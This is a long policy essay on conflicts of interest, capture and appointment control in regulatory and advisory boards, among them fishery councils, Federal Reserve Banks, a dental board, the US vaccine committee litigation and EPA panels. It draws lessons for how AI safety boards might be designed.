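The eight US Regional Fishery Management Councils reserve no seats for conservationists, people who eat fish, or people who will want to fish in 30 years. Fishing interests have always held most of the appointed seats. Okey (2003), in *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States*, found that commercial fishing held 49 per cent of them between 1990 and 2001, recreational fishing 33 per cent, and everyone else 17 per cent.

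#### Looser rules on conflicts

Congress exempted council members' fishing interests from the general conflict-of-interest law. A member must disclose these interests publicly, but she loses her vote only if a decision would affect them significantly and predictably, for example because she has more than 10 per cent of the catch or of the boats in the fishery. If a fishery earns $50 million a year, a member whose boats land 9 per cent of the catch may vote on its limits, although her share is worth $4.5 million a year. An ordinary federal adviser could need a waiver for a far smaller stake. Even a member above the threshold may join the discussion and state for the record how she would have voted, according to a briefing by the New England Fishery Management Council (2025).

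These rules exist because the seats are meant for fishers, and almost all fishers have a stake in fishing. But the rules rarely stop anyone from voting. NOAA reported one recusal by a council member in 2023, under the general law rather than the 10 per cent rule. The member's company had a government contract to collect data on the fish in question, an interest the exemption did not cover. In the same year, scientists on the committee that advises the Pacific council stood aside 13 times because they had worked on, or supervised, the analysis under review.

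#### The case that fishers captured the councils

*Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils* (Eagle, Newkirk and Thompson, 2003) is the best-known case against the councils. The Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigned for stricter protection of the oceans, initiated and paid for the study. At the time, more than a third of the fish stocks whose condition was known were overfished, meaning too few fish were left. Sixty per cent of the appointed members had a direct financial interest in the fisheries they managed. The government could reject the councils' plans but seldom did.

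In a survey of four councils, more than half of the members who answered said that environmental interests were underrepresented. About a third had at some point thought it unfair that a colleague with a financial interest in a decision took part in it.

The study also explains how two opposing groups can fail to check each other. Commercial and recreational fishers compete for shares of the catch, but both gain from a higher total. Suppose scientists think a stock can sustain a catch of 1,000 tonnes, and each group wants 600. The council can disappoint one or both groups, or it can set the limit at 1,200 tonnes and satisfy both at the expense of future fishers. Large and small AI developers might similarly fight over who should pay for safety tests, then agree to require fewer of them.

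The evidence from votes is less clear. Holahan (2012), in *Investigating interest group representation on the Pacific Fisheries Management Council*, mapped how the council's members voted from 2006 to 2009. He reasoned that if commercial fishers had captured the council, they should have voted as a bloc. Instead, where members came from explained their votes better than their interest group did.

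This is evidence against a single commercial bloc, but not against the influence of fishing in general. An earlier study by Thomas and colleagues, summarised in Dovell's *Capture of the United States Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2018), found that government officials on the councils tended to vote with their own state's fishing interests. The two results are consistent if, for example, an Oregon official and an Oregon trawler owner both vote for Oregon's fleet. But only four of the eight councils record how individuals vote, so neither result necessarily applies to all eight.

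Dovell studied catch limits instead of votes. She expected seats for fishing interests to raise limits before 2010, when councils could ignore their scientists' recommendations, but found no significant effect. After 2010, when the recommendations became a ceiling, she found that recreational members did have an effect, which was the opposite of what she had predicted. Her study is an undergraduate thesis, and its failure to find an effect does not prove that fishers had no influence. For example, if nearly every council has a large majority of fishers, small differences in their share of seats may not matter much.

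#### What happened when limits became binding

Congress reduced what the councils could decide without changing who sat on them. In 1996 it required them to rebuild overfished stocks, normally within ten years. A 2006 law added annual catch limits and barred councils from setting them above the level their scientists recommended.

Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, tested the rebuilding rule by comparing American stocks with similar ones in the European Union, which had no such rule until 2013. Between 1990 and 2016, stocks under American rebuilding plans grew by 52 per cent relative to the European ones. Frank and Oremus also compared American stocks before and after the law changed in 1996, and found that depleted stocks kept shrinking under the old law but recovered under the new one. Catches and revenue eventually returned to their earlier levels or rose above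 them, so the fishers also gained from a rule that many of them had resisted.

Official figures also show that fish stocks have improved. In the government's 2023 count, reported by the Congressional Research Service, 18 per cent of stocks with a known status were overfished, down from more than a third when Eagle and colleagues wrote. Fifty stocks had recovered.

Defenders of the councils can fairly say that this recovery happened while fishing interests held most of the appointed seats. Their share was 82 per cent in Okey's data and still 78 per cent in 2023, so the improvement did not depend on removing them. Critics can reply that the councils did much better once Congress had taken away the choice that tempted them most, and that Frank and Oremus found stocks recovered more strongly where fishers kept to the limits.

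Commercial fishing's share of seats is a poor predictor of how well a council did. In New England, where commercial fishers held half of the appointed seats in 2023, catches often exceeded the limits. The North Pacific council has a commercial majority, yet it has kept the Bering Sea groundfish catch under a cap of two million tonnes since the 1980s. Among other differences between the regions, New England's waters are warming fast and its fishers have long distrusted the people who manage them.

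By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture is stronger in the fisheries than in most areas, because the law clearly states that councils must prevent overfishing, and anyone can check whether they did. Nobody has shown how much of the overfishing came from industry pressure and how much from bad data or honest optimism about the fish. Welch (2013), in *The Second Commons*, accepts that the industry dominates the councils and that the capture explanation has some support, but doubts that capture accounts for most of the councils' failures. Gaps like this are common in research on capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, recall that Richard Posner was already complaining in 1974 that the research had not been systematic.

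### The Federal Reserve Banks

The 12 Federal Reserve Banks are the regional arms of the US central bank. They lend to commercial banks and supervise many of them. GAO (2011) examined how they are governed after the financial crisis had raised doubts about their boards. Each board has nine directors in three classes:

- Commercial banks in the region elect three Class A directors to represent them.
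- The same banks elect three Class B directors to represent the public.
- The Federal Reserve Board in Washington appoints three Class C directors, also to represent the public.

Six of the nine directors on each Federal Reserve Bank's board are meant to represent the public, but member banks elect three of those six as well as the three who represent the banks. The law says that those who choose the public's representatives (Classes B and C) should consider farming, commerce, labour and consumers, among others, but it reserves no seat for any of them. POGO's *GAO Raises Serious Concerns about Conflicts of Interest and Inadequate Transparency* notes GAO's finding that directors of all three classes can have ties to the financial sector.

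The directors oversee the Reserve Bank's management and budget, but they do not examine banks or approve loans to them. Until 2010, all nine also helped choose the Reserve Bank's president, who runs it and takes part in setting national interest rates. The Board in Washington had to approve their choice.

In 2008 the Federal Reserve lent large sums to keep the financial system going, and some of the money went to the firms of Reserve Bank directors. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, sat on the board of the New York Federal Reserve while his bank was using several of the emergency programmes. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve also provided about $30 billion to help JPMorgan buy a failing rival, Bear Stearns. According to HousingWire, the Government Accountability Office found 18 current and former directors with ties to companies that received emergency loans.

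Dimon served openly as a banker, but the chair of the New York Fed's board, Stephen Friedman, was a Class C director, who was supposed to represent the public. He was also a director and shareholder of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. This was allowed until September 2008, when Goldman became a bank holding company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The New York Fed asked for a waiver so that he could stay, and he bought more Goldman shares before it was granted. He resigned in May 2009, saying that he had followed the rules.

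GAO did not find that any of this affected who got loans. American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed* quotes its conclusion that there was no evidence the boards took part directly in decisions on the emergency programmes. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, said GAO had found no special treatment of directors' firms. The overlap of 18 directors proves little by itself, since the programmes were open to many institutions and large banks would have used them anyway. Fox Business' *Regional Feds urged to avoid conflicts of interest* reports GAO's concern that such ties "can create the appearance of a conflict" even where no actual one exists. A central bank has reason to avoid that appearance when it is rescuing unpopular companies with public money.

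The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, took away the Class A directors' vote on the president. Banks had elected six of the nine directors who chose the president, and now elect three of the six. GAO later recommended a more varied choice of directors, stricter conflict-of-interest policies and more openness about how the boards work. The Federal Reserve Board told GAO it agreed.

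Bankers kept their seats, though, and this continued to cause some embarrassment. The chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank was a Class A director of the San Francisco Reserve Bank until March 2023, when his bank collapsed under that Reserve Bank's supervision. Nobody has shown that his seat made the supervisors more lenient, but it was hard to explain to the public why he had it.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

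In American states, licensing boards decide who may work in occupations from medicine to hairdressing, and most board members usually belong to the occupation they regulate. The board in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) had eight members: six practising dentists elected by the state's dentists, one dental hygienist, and one consumer appointed by the governor. The dentists could outvote everyone else, and the beauticians and shop owners who wanted to offer services that dentists also sold had no seat.

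In the 1990s North Carolina's dentists began to whiten teeth, and most members of the state dental board earned substantial fees from it. By about 2003 people who were not dentists were offering the service for less in salons and shopping centres. Dentists complained to the board, mainly about the low prices and rarely about harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry, and the board would have had to go to court to enforce its view that it did. The letters drove the newcomers out of the market without a court case.

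The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found that the board had illegally suppressed competition. The board replied that, as a state agency, it was exempt from competition law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it, and nobody in the state government had reviewed the letters.

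The Court still allowed states to put dentists in charge of dentistry. Three dissenting justices thought that even requiring supervision went too far, since states had long run such boards. They also asked how many practitioners it takes to control a board, which the majority had left unclear. Whitening can harm teeth, and dentists are better placed than most people to know it. But a board mainly worried about harm would have wanted evidence of it before threatening people with prosecution.

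The case resembles Stigler's account of how industries use regulation to keep competitors out. It also meets Carpenter and Moss's tests better than the other examples, because the board acted deliberately, the newcomers left as a direct result, and customers lost a cheaper service even though there was little evidence that it had endangered them.

### What went with agreement and what went with capture

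The five cases chosen here can suggest what to look for, but they cannot prove that a formula for allocating seats causes agreement or capture. They come from three countries and deal with very different subjects, and several are well known because something went wrong. None can be compared with an impartial board that faced the same decisions.

| Body | Who has the seats | Who can decide a split | Who has no seat | What evaluators or events showed |
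|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Pay Commission | 3 employer, 3 worker, 3 independent | The independents | Unemployed people, customers | Agreed advice in 1998, 2024 and 2025 |
| Mindestlohnkommission | 3 employer, 3 worker, a chair; 2 academics without votes | The chair | Unemployed people, customers | Unions outvoted in 2023, unanimity in 2025 |
| Fishery councils | Mostly commercial and recreational fishers, with officials | Varies; commercial members alone in the North Pacific | Future fishers; conservationists have no reserved seat | Overfishing, then recovery under binding rules |
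| Federal Reserve Banks | 3 directors for banks, 6 for the public | Until 2010, the six directors whom banks elected | Labour and consumers have no reserved seat | Conflicts, but no evidence that directors steered loans |
| North Carolina dental board | 6 dentists, 1 hygienist, 1 consumer | The dentists | Competitors who were not dentists | Illegal suppression of competition |

Boards agreed most easily when neither side could win without neutral votes and the members were negotiating over a number. It also helped if someone outside the board had set a target or might step in if they failed. The British commission met all these conditions. Germany's had only one neutral vote and, in 2023, no agreed target, and its consensus broke down. It reached consensus again two years later with the same division of seats, which suggests that the target and the threat of a new law mattered at least as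 much as how the seats were divided.

Board members could bargain in the same way over some decisions about AI, such as the length of a testing period or the number of early users. They would have little room to compromise on others, such as whether to publish a model's files.

Agreement is a good sign only if the people a deal would harm are represented. North Carolina's dentists agreed easily with one another. Commercial and recreational fishers could agree on a larger catch because the harm fell in later years. Even the British record would look less impressive if employers and unions had reached agreement at the expense of people without jobs. The commission's independent members make that less likely but can't rule it out.

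Capture, or the suspicion of it, was strongest where most voting members stood to gain from the same decision and nobody outside the board checked them closely. This fully describes the dental board and describes the fishery councils before 1996 fairly well. It fits the Federal Reserve Banks less well, because their directors had little power over the loans that benefited their firms.

In all three American cases, the interested members stayed on the board. The main remedy was to give them less freedom to decide the questions on which their interests conflicted most with the public's, rather than to add seats for the opposing side. Congress set a scientific limit on what the fishery councils could allow and took one vote away from the bankers, and the Supreme Court told states to supervise their dentists.

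## Can whoever appoints the members control the board?

Outside checks limited what fishers, bankers and dentists could do with their seats, but such checks depend on the officials who apply them. An appointing authority that dislikes a board's advice can replace the members, and both designs give it a respectable reason. It can say that the members had conflicts of interest, or that the board left out important viewpoints. The complaint is usually partly true, because most experts have some tie to their field and no board includes every viewpoint.

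### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, since 1964. Several laws give its advice unusual force. Most private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient, and a federal programme buys children's vaccines from a list the committee sets.

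On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members. Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines for years, described them as a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He appointed the first replacements two days later. He also removed medical societies from the working groups that review evidence for the committee, saying they were special interest groups.

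The published data offer little support for the charge about industry. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in August 2025 that the proportion of the committee's members who declared a conflict of interest had fallen from 43 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent in 2024, equivalent to less than one person on a committee of 17. Most of the remaining conflicts came from research funding, while consulting fees and shares had almost disappeared.

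Declarations can be incomplete. In 2009 the health department's inspector general found at least one omission in 97 per cent of the disclosure forms that the CDC had approved for its outside advisers in 2007. But that finding covered all the CDC's committees, and it was old by 2025. An official worried about undeclared ties could have checked the forms again and removed any advisers who had them.

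Kennedy's department also gave a reason unrelated to conflicts of interest, which was that the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028 if the members had served out their terms. An appointing authority can also have ties of its own. Kennedy had made millions of dollars working with lawyers who were suing a vaccine manufacturer, according to *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

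### The same arguments at the environment agency

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees. Members had to give up either the grant or the seat. Pruitt argued that people who took the agency's money could not give it independent advice. The rule did not apply to scientists paid by regulated companies, so it mainly affected university researchers.

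The financial tie Pruitt identified was real but weak. A professor with an EPA grant to study lung disease depends on the agency for money, but the grant rarely depends on whether her committee recommends a stricter limit on soot. A consultant to a power company may have a more direct stake in that limit.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged Pruitt's bar under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees to be "fairly balanced". A district judge dismissed the case because he thought the phrase gave a court no standard to apply. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020), the federal appeals court in Boston disagreed. It accepted that an agency can strike many different balances, but held that a court can still ask whether a committee's balance is fair given its job. It did not decide whether the bar was lawful. That year, two other courts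 found that the EPA had not properly explained the bar, and the agency dropped it.

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed everyone on the agency's two main scientific boards, more than 40 people. He said the previous administration's policies had distorted the membership, and invited the dismissed members to apply again. Two of them sued, complaining that the new committee on air pollution had nobody from industry. In 2022 a federal judge declined to halt the committee's work. In January 2025 the new Trump administration again dismissed the members of both boards, saying it wanted to reverse the boards' politicisation.

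Regan had the better excuse, because the boards he inherited were partly the result of a rule that courts had rejected. But he could have replaced members as their terms ended. By dismissing them all at once, he made it easier for the next administration to present the same step as normal.

### What the judge decided about the vaccine committee

The 2020 decision helped the American Academy of Pediatrics, other medical organisations and several patients challenge Kennedy's new vaccine committee. On March 16, 2026, in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Kennedy*, district judge Brian Murphy found that the challengers would probably win. Until he could decide the case fully, he suspended 13 members' appointments and all the votes the new committee had taken.

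The plaintiffs first had to show that the committee affected them enough to give them standing, the right to bring the case. Murphy relied on earlier rulings that Congress required balance partly so that people directly affected by a committee's work would be represented on it. When an agency ignores the requirement, those people suffer an injury of their own. Doctors and patients have a direct interest in advice on vaccines. By the same reasoning, people who use an AI model might be able to sue over an unbalanced federal committee on AI, but the company that sells the model might be able to sue as well.

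The judge then had to decide whether he could review the balance. He agreed that agencies deserve some deference on scientific appointments. But he adopted another court's argument that Congress had passed the Act to constrain the government's discretion, and so presumably had not meant to prevent courts from reviewing the balance.

The committee's charter gave him a standard to apply, because it required members to have expertise in vaccines or immunisation. Of the 15 people then on the committee, he found that at most six had any meaningful experience with vaccines. Two of those six had joined too recently for the lawsuit to cover them, and he simply assumed that they were qualified. Among the 13 he did examine:

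- six had no relevant experience in the evidence before him, including an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon;
- three had some experience but not enough to count as experts, including a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025;
- four had experience that he did not dispute.

The Act requires a balance of viewpoints, but the judge held that people without expertise do not represent any viewpoint within the relevant expert community. Adding such people because they doubt the accepted science therefore does not make a committee more balanced. This principle is easier to apply to vaccines than to AI, where people disagree about whether the relevant experts are engineers, economists, security specialists or all of them. If an AI committee's charter required only that members be distinguished, a court would have few criteria for assessing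 them.

Murphy also objected to how Kennedy had chosen the members. In the usual process, which took about two years, the CDC invited nominations from a wide range of professional groups, collected references and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the candidates. Kennedy appointed his first members less than four months after taking office, and his department published no call for candidates in the government's official journal. The department never explained why it departed from its own procedures.

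One of those procedures was a membership balance plan, which set out the mix of specialities the CDC wanted and how it would look for candidates. Until December 16, 2025, federal rules required an agency to write such a plan whenever it set up or renewed a committee. The vaccine committee still had its old plan, which the judge could use as evidence. An agency that now sets up an AI committee doesn't have to write one, so a future court may find it harder to show that the agency ignored its own idea of balance.

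The plaintiffs also argued that the committee was under undue influence and that most of its members shared Kennedy's views on vaccines. The judge did not need to rule on influence, the most important question about control, because the court had already found problems with expertise and process. The case against Kennedy would have been much harder to prove if he had spent two years choosing 15 vaccine experts who all agreed with him.

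The judge also did not reinstate the dismissed members. The government wanted him to suspend only as many new members as necessary to restore balance, while the plaintiffs wanted him to stop the committee from meeting. He rejected both requests because choosing which members to suspend would have meant designing the committee himself, and banning meetings would have meant assuming that the department could not assemble a lawful committee. The order therefore limited whom Kennedy could appoint but not whom he could dismiss.

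### The replies and the appeal

The government told the court that all the members had advanced degrees and that their experience covered a wide range of clinical work and research. Retsef Levi, the professor of operations management and one of the suspended members, objected to a judge assessing them at all. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026) quotes him as saying that he did not understand how the judge thought himself qualified to do so. The article appeared in the newsletter of Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines that Kennedy once chaired and that has tried to join the case.

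Levi has a point that judges are not vaccine experts either, but a judge can compare the members' published biographies with the qualifications in the charter, which is what Murphy did. He did not rule on whether Levi's research was right. He also noted that the government had offered no evidence beyond those biographies, and that better evidence might show more expertise.

In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee. The government's lawyers also argued that Kennedy could act without the committee's vote, calling it a "purely advisory entity," as Owermohle and colleagues report. If the court had accepted that argument, the committee's membership would have been almost irrelevant. When the judge asked whether a court could review official advice to catch measles, the government's lawyer said no. The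 judge suspended the new schedule as well. He reasoned that the agency at least had to consider the committee's recommendations because Congress had tied insurance and other benefits to them.

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members, not the parts of the order that dealt with the schedule and the votes. The appeals court in Boston considered the challenge on October 6. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), the court's chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. He also found it hard to tell what harm the suspension was meant to prevent.

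Those doubts are more about the remedy than the finding that the committee was unbalanced. They still matter, because a right to a balanced committee is of little use if a court cannot stop an unbalanced one from working. The court's docket showed no decision as of November 10, according to *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (thevaccinecourt, 2026), a newsletter on vaccine injury claims.

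### A year without a meeting

The vaccine committee last met in December 2025. The CDC cancelled the committee's meetings in March, June and October 2026, and the next is due in February 2027. In CIDRAP's *HHS asks for expedited appeal of court ruling on US vaccine policy*, Kennedy says that the court order left the committee unable to do its work, and the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics replies that the government could restore a lawful committee at any time.

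The order left Kennedy free to appoint new people. His lawyer told the appeals court that any new committee would face another lawsuit. That fear is reasonable, because no court has said exactly what mix of members would be lawful, but it hardly explains why the department waited until October 30 to invite nominations. The deadline is December 31, and the notice does not specify whether the suspended members will return, as Demasi (2026) points out in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*.

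Meanwhile, the department had changed the standard that the first set of appointees failed to meet. A May 2026 notice in the Federal Register withdrew the charter's April renewal and re-established the committee. CIDRAP reports that a rewritten charter shifts the committee's focus beyond vaccines and redefines its members' qualifications. The department said the changes clarified the committee's role and preserved its mission. The plaintiffs' lawyer called them an attempt to make things look better on paper. Whatever the motive, a charter offers weak protection if the appointing authority can rewrite it after losing in court.

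The lack of a committee has affected insurance coverage. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, covers it by law, but private insurers don't have to without a recommendation. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) describes a 63-year-old with asthma who had to pay $40 for it. Many plans don't have to cover a newly recommended vaccine immediately, so a recommendation in January 2027 might not take full effect until January 2029. Most established vaccines remain free because earlier recommendations still stand.

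Court review can stop a badly chosen board from giving advice but cannot replace it with a good one. An official who prefers no advice to unwelcome advice may not mind waiting for a new board.

### The reporting line of the US AI testing centre

An appointing authority can also control a body without replacing a board. The US government's AI testing centre, known until recently as CAISI, has employees rather than outside members, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement does not protect it. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

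Some people welcome a closer connection to the White House because it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Even an independent testing centre does little for safety if nobody listens to it. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's more influential institute.

Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry or the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, also worries that the administration treats AI safety as a national security matter, an approach that encourages secrecy and neglects consumer protection and civil rights. He thinks officials should explain such important decisions in public.

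The new arrangement may change less than either side expects. The centre already belonged to the Commerce Department, whose head the president appoints, and it had lost a director within days of hiring him. An informal channel to the White House does make it harder to find out who asked for a change in a report. Critics would worry less about this if the centre still published its findings, because readers could compare its tests with officials' statements about them. In August Congress began asking why publication had stopped.

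The White House can also choose which advisers to ask. According to the Associated Press, the president has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose first members were almost all current or former heads of technology companies. An official who can take a question to a different body can get different advice without dismissing anyone.

### Which protections hold

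Fixed terms did not protect the members of any of these boards. Vaccine advisers served for up to four years and the EPA's scientists usually for three, but both could lose their seats at any time. Staggered terms stop a new government from replacing a majority at once only if it has to let members finish their terms. If it can dismiss them early, staggered terms may even give it a motive to do so, as the remark about 2028 suggests.

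The missing protection was a rule that an authority can remove members only for cause, such as misconduct or a serious undeclared conflict. A promise of independence does not protect members from removal. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening tests and other preventive care that insurers must cover. By law, its members must be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. But in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, decided less than three weeks after Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee, the Supreme Court held that he could remove the task force's members at will.

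The US Constitution makes it harder to protect members of public boards with real power from dismissal. The Court treated the task force's members as officers who could lawfully hold their posts because the health secretary supervised them. If no official could dismiss them or overrule their recommendations, the president would have had to nominate them and the Senate confirm them. A US board that could block the release of an AI model would face a similar problem. Company boards and purely advisory panels have more freedom, and Meta's Oversight Board protects its members from dismissal without cause.

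Even a rule that members can be removed only for cause depends on who applies it. If the appointing authority decides for itself what counts as a serious conflict, it can cite an old research grant to dismiss anyone it wants to remove. It would be safer to have an ethics official or a court check the evidence against each member separately. If Kennedy had needed such a review in 2025, he could probably have removed few of the 17 members.

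Letting outside groups nominate members limits whom the appointing authority can choose as replacements. German employer and union federations propose the members of the Minimum Wage Commission, so a minister cannot fill either side with friends. This works only if the authority has to choose from the list and fill vacancies by a deadline. It also gives power to the nominators, who may be no more neutral than the minister. For example, state governors nominate members of the American fishery councils, and most members have come from fishing.

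The courts took nine months to enforce the law against Kennedy, and by then his committee had changed its advice on flu, Covid and hepatitis B vaccines. A legal challenge also needs a law that applies to the board, someone with standing and a written standard. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover the UN's scientific panel on AI or the boards of AI companies, so a dismissed member would have to look for protection in the body's own rules or a contract.

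All these protections also keep bad members in place. If an industry had captured a board, rules against dismissal would make it harder for an elected government to repair the damage. Staggered terms with removal only for cause are a reasonable compromise, since they let a government change a board gradually but require it to justify removing anyone sooner. Neither measure would determine whom a body such as the AI testing centre reports to, or whether it publishes its findings.

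## Which boards do people accept as legitimate?

Rules against dismissal protect a board's members, but they can't make anyone accept its decisions. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, treats legitimacy as a shared belief that people ought to comply with a decision even if it hurts them and they could easily evade it. The more people lose from a decision, the more legitimacy it needs. A panel that only summarises research needs fairly little. A board needs much more if it delays a company's most valuable product or approves a model many people fear.

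### Participation, procedure and results

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation, which makes a government respond to what they want, mainly because they can vote it out. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve problems people share. Scharpf counts independent courts, central banks and regulators as sources of output legitimacy because they protect policy from politicians' self-interest and from passing majorities. Elected politicians can usually still change the law that makes a regulator independent.

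The political scientist Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between participation and results. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), she judges a process by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. She thinks good results can make up for little participation, and strong participation for poor results, but good procedure can't make up for a lack of either. Bad procedure can damage both. In 1999, for example, the European Commission resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, and the scandal overshadowed its work on enlarging the EU. Scharpf is more doubtful about such trade-offs and thinks results can never fully replace participation.

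An impartial board relies mainly on output legitimacy. It asks the public to trust that qualified people with no stake will get the answer right. Screening and declarations of interests also give it some throughput legitimacy. An interest-balanced board relies more on input legitimacy, because the affected groups take part, and on a procedure that lets no side dominate. But its input legitimacy is weaker than a parliament's, since voters can't remove its members.

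An AI safety board can't easily base its legitimacy on results, at least in its early years. If it blocks a dangerous model and no disaster happens, critics can say none would have happened anyway. Schmidt observes that procedure matters especially for bodies whose results stay uncertain for some time. An impartial AI board would therefore have to depend heavily on its procedure. The dispute over the UN panel's independence was largely about procedure, and Google's council collapsed over its membership before it had any results to defend.

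### Whom experts represent

In *Fairly Balanced*, political scientist Mark Brown (2008) argues that US agencies apply a double standard to their advisory committees, judging experts by professional competence and representative members by political interests. He thinks this exaggerates the experts' objectivity and underrates what the representatives know. Universities lobby for research money, so scientists can be an interest group themselves. Different disciplines also assess the same problem differently, often with conflicting political implications.

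Brown criticises a 1999 court decision about a committee reviewing plans for a study of diesel exhaust in mines. Mine owners complained that the committee had no expert on diesel processes and no member recommended by the companies or unions. The court replied that scientific peer review was "politically neutral and technocratic" and needed only expertise in the scientific method. Brown argues that values and assumptions affect peer review too. On an AI board, for example, the reviewers of a safety test would have to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more dangerous model, a choice that statistics alone can't settle.

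Brown proposes that committees balance perspectives instead of interests. A perspective is a set of questions, concerns and knowledge that people gain from shared experience or training. Someone with an interest usually wants a particular outcome, while someone with a perspective notices particular things and may still change her mind about what to do. In Brown's example, understanding what it is like to have cancer requires a patient's perspective, but treating it requires technical expertise. Both perspectives deserve respect, but the people who hold them aren't equally qualified on every question.

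By this standard, experts also represent people, because each brings the outlook of a profession and a social background. Twelve machine learning researchers with no financial ties would pass a conflict-of-interest test but would represent a narrow range of perspectives. A nurse who uses an AI system on night shifts might ask what happens when it fails and no doctor is available, even if she doesn't speak for a nurses' union.

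Brown argues that to balance interests fairly, a committee would have to match each group's seats to its share of the population, which is impossible on a committee small enough for serious discussion. His approach avoids this problem because perspectives don't need proportional seats. Some theorists, however, think that one person can't convey all the differences within a group.

In practice, a perspective is hard to separate from an interest. An engineer at an AI company knows how companies test models, but she also has a salary and perhaps shares. Brown agrees with the consumer group Public Citizen, which in a 1989 report rejected separate conflict-of-interest requirements for experts and representatives and recommended one set of reporting rules for all members. A single set of rules would stop agencies from avoiding disclosure by calling an expert a representative, but it would not settle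 how large a stake is too large.

### Findings and bargains

One reply to Brown is that members who openly represent somebody may start to negotiate over the facts. Suppose an industry member puts the chance that a safeguard will fail at 2 per cent, and a campaigner puts it at 20 per cent. They could settle on 11 per cent to end the argument, although no evidence supports that figure. A wage commission can split the difference because its job is to set a wage, but a safety board is trying to estimate a risk. Readers who suspected a bargain would have little reason to believe the rest of the board's report.

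Brown shares some of this worry. He distinguishes making members' perspectives explicit from turning a committee into an arena for interest groups and political parties. He thinks an advisory committee should seek agreement through argument and, if that fails, explain the reasons for each position. If the two members still disagreed, they would publish both estimates with the evidence for each. This works for a board that only advises, but a board that has to approve or block a release can't leave the question open.

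A panel whose members are all impartial may still bargain. If it needs consensus, as the UN's does, it may soften a finding to keep a reluctant member.

A more serious problem is that an appointing authority has to learn candidates' opinions in order to balance them, and it can use that information to choose people who agree with it. Brown proposes a more transparent selection process in which the public can nominate candidates and comment on them. But publicity did not stop Robert F. Kennedy Jr. from replacing the members of the vaccine committee, so transparency may restrain only officials who care about public criticism.

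### Experiments on who takes part

Researchers have tested some of these ideas by giving randomly chosen groups different accounts of who took part in a decision. In *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) showed a newspaper article to 2,138 Belgian citizens and about 220 leaders of food, packaging and hospitality companies. The article described an invented plan by the European Environment Agency to require organic packaging for all food. The versions differed only in whom the agency had consulted. The table gives the average acceptance of the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

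| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone who wished to comment | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Citizens clearly preferred the mixed committee, even to a consultation open to everyone. They rated a committee of business groups no better than consulting nobody. Company leaders also gave the mixed committee the highest score, but its lead over a business-only committee could be due to chance. Only 4.4 per cent of the company leaders contacted took part, so their answers are weaker evidence.

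None of this changed what people thought of the rule itself. Average acceptance of the decision was about 0.7 among citizens and 0.6 among company leaders, whichever version they read. Right-wing citizens, who tended to dislike the rule, accepted it much more if they thought well of the procedure. At the far right of the political scale, predicted acceptance was 0.80 among those who rated the procedure highly and 0.36 among those who rated it poorly. But the experiment did not assign these ratings, and people may rate a procedure more highly because they like its decision. Most of the citizens already favoured the rule, which left fewer opponents to persuade.

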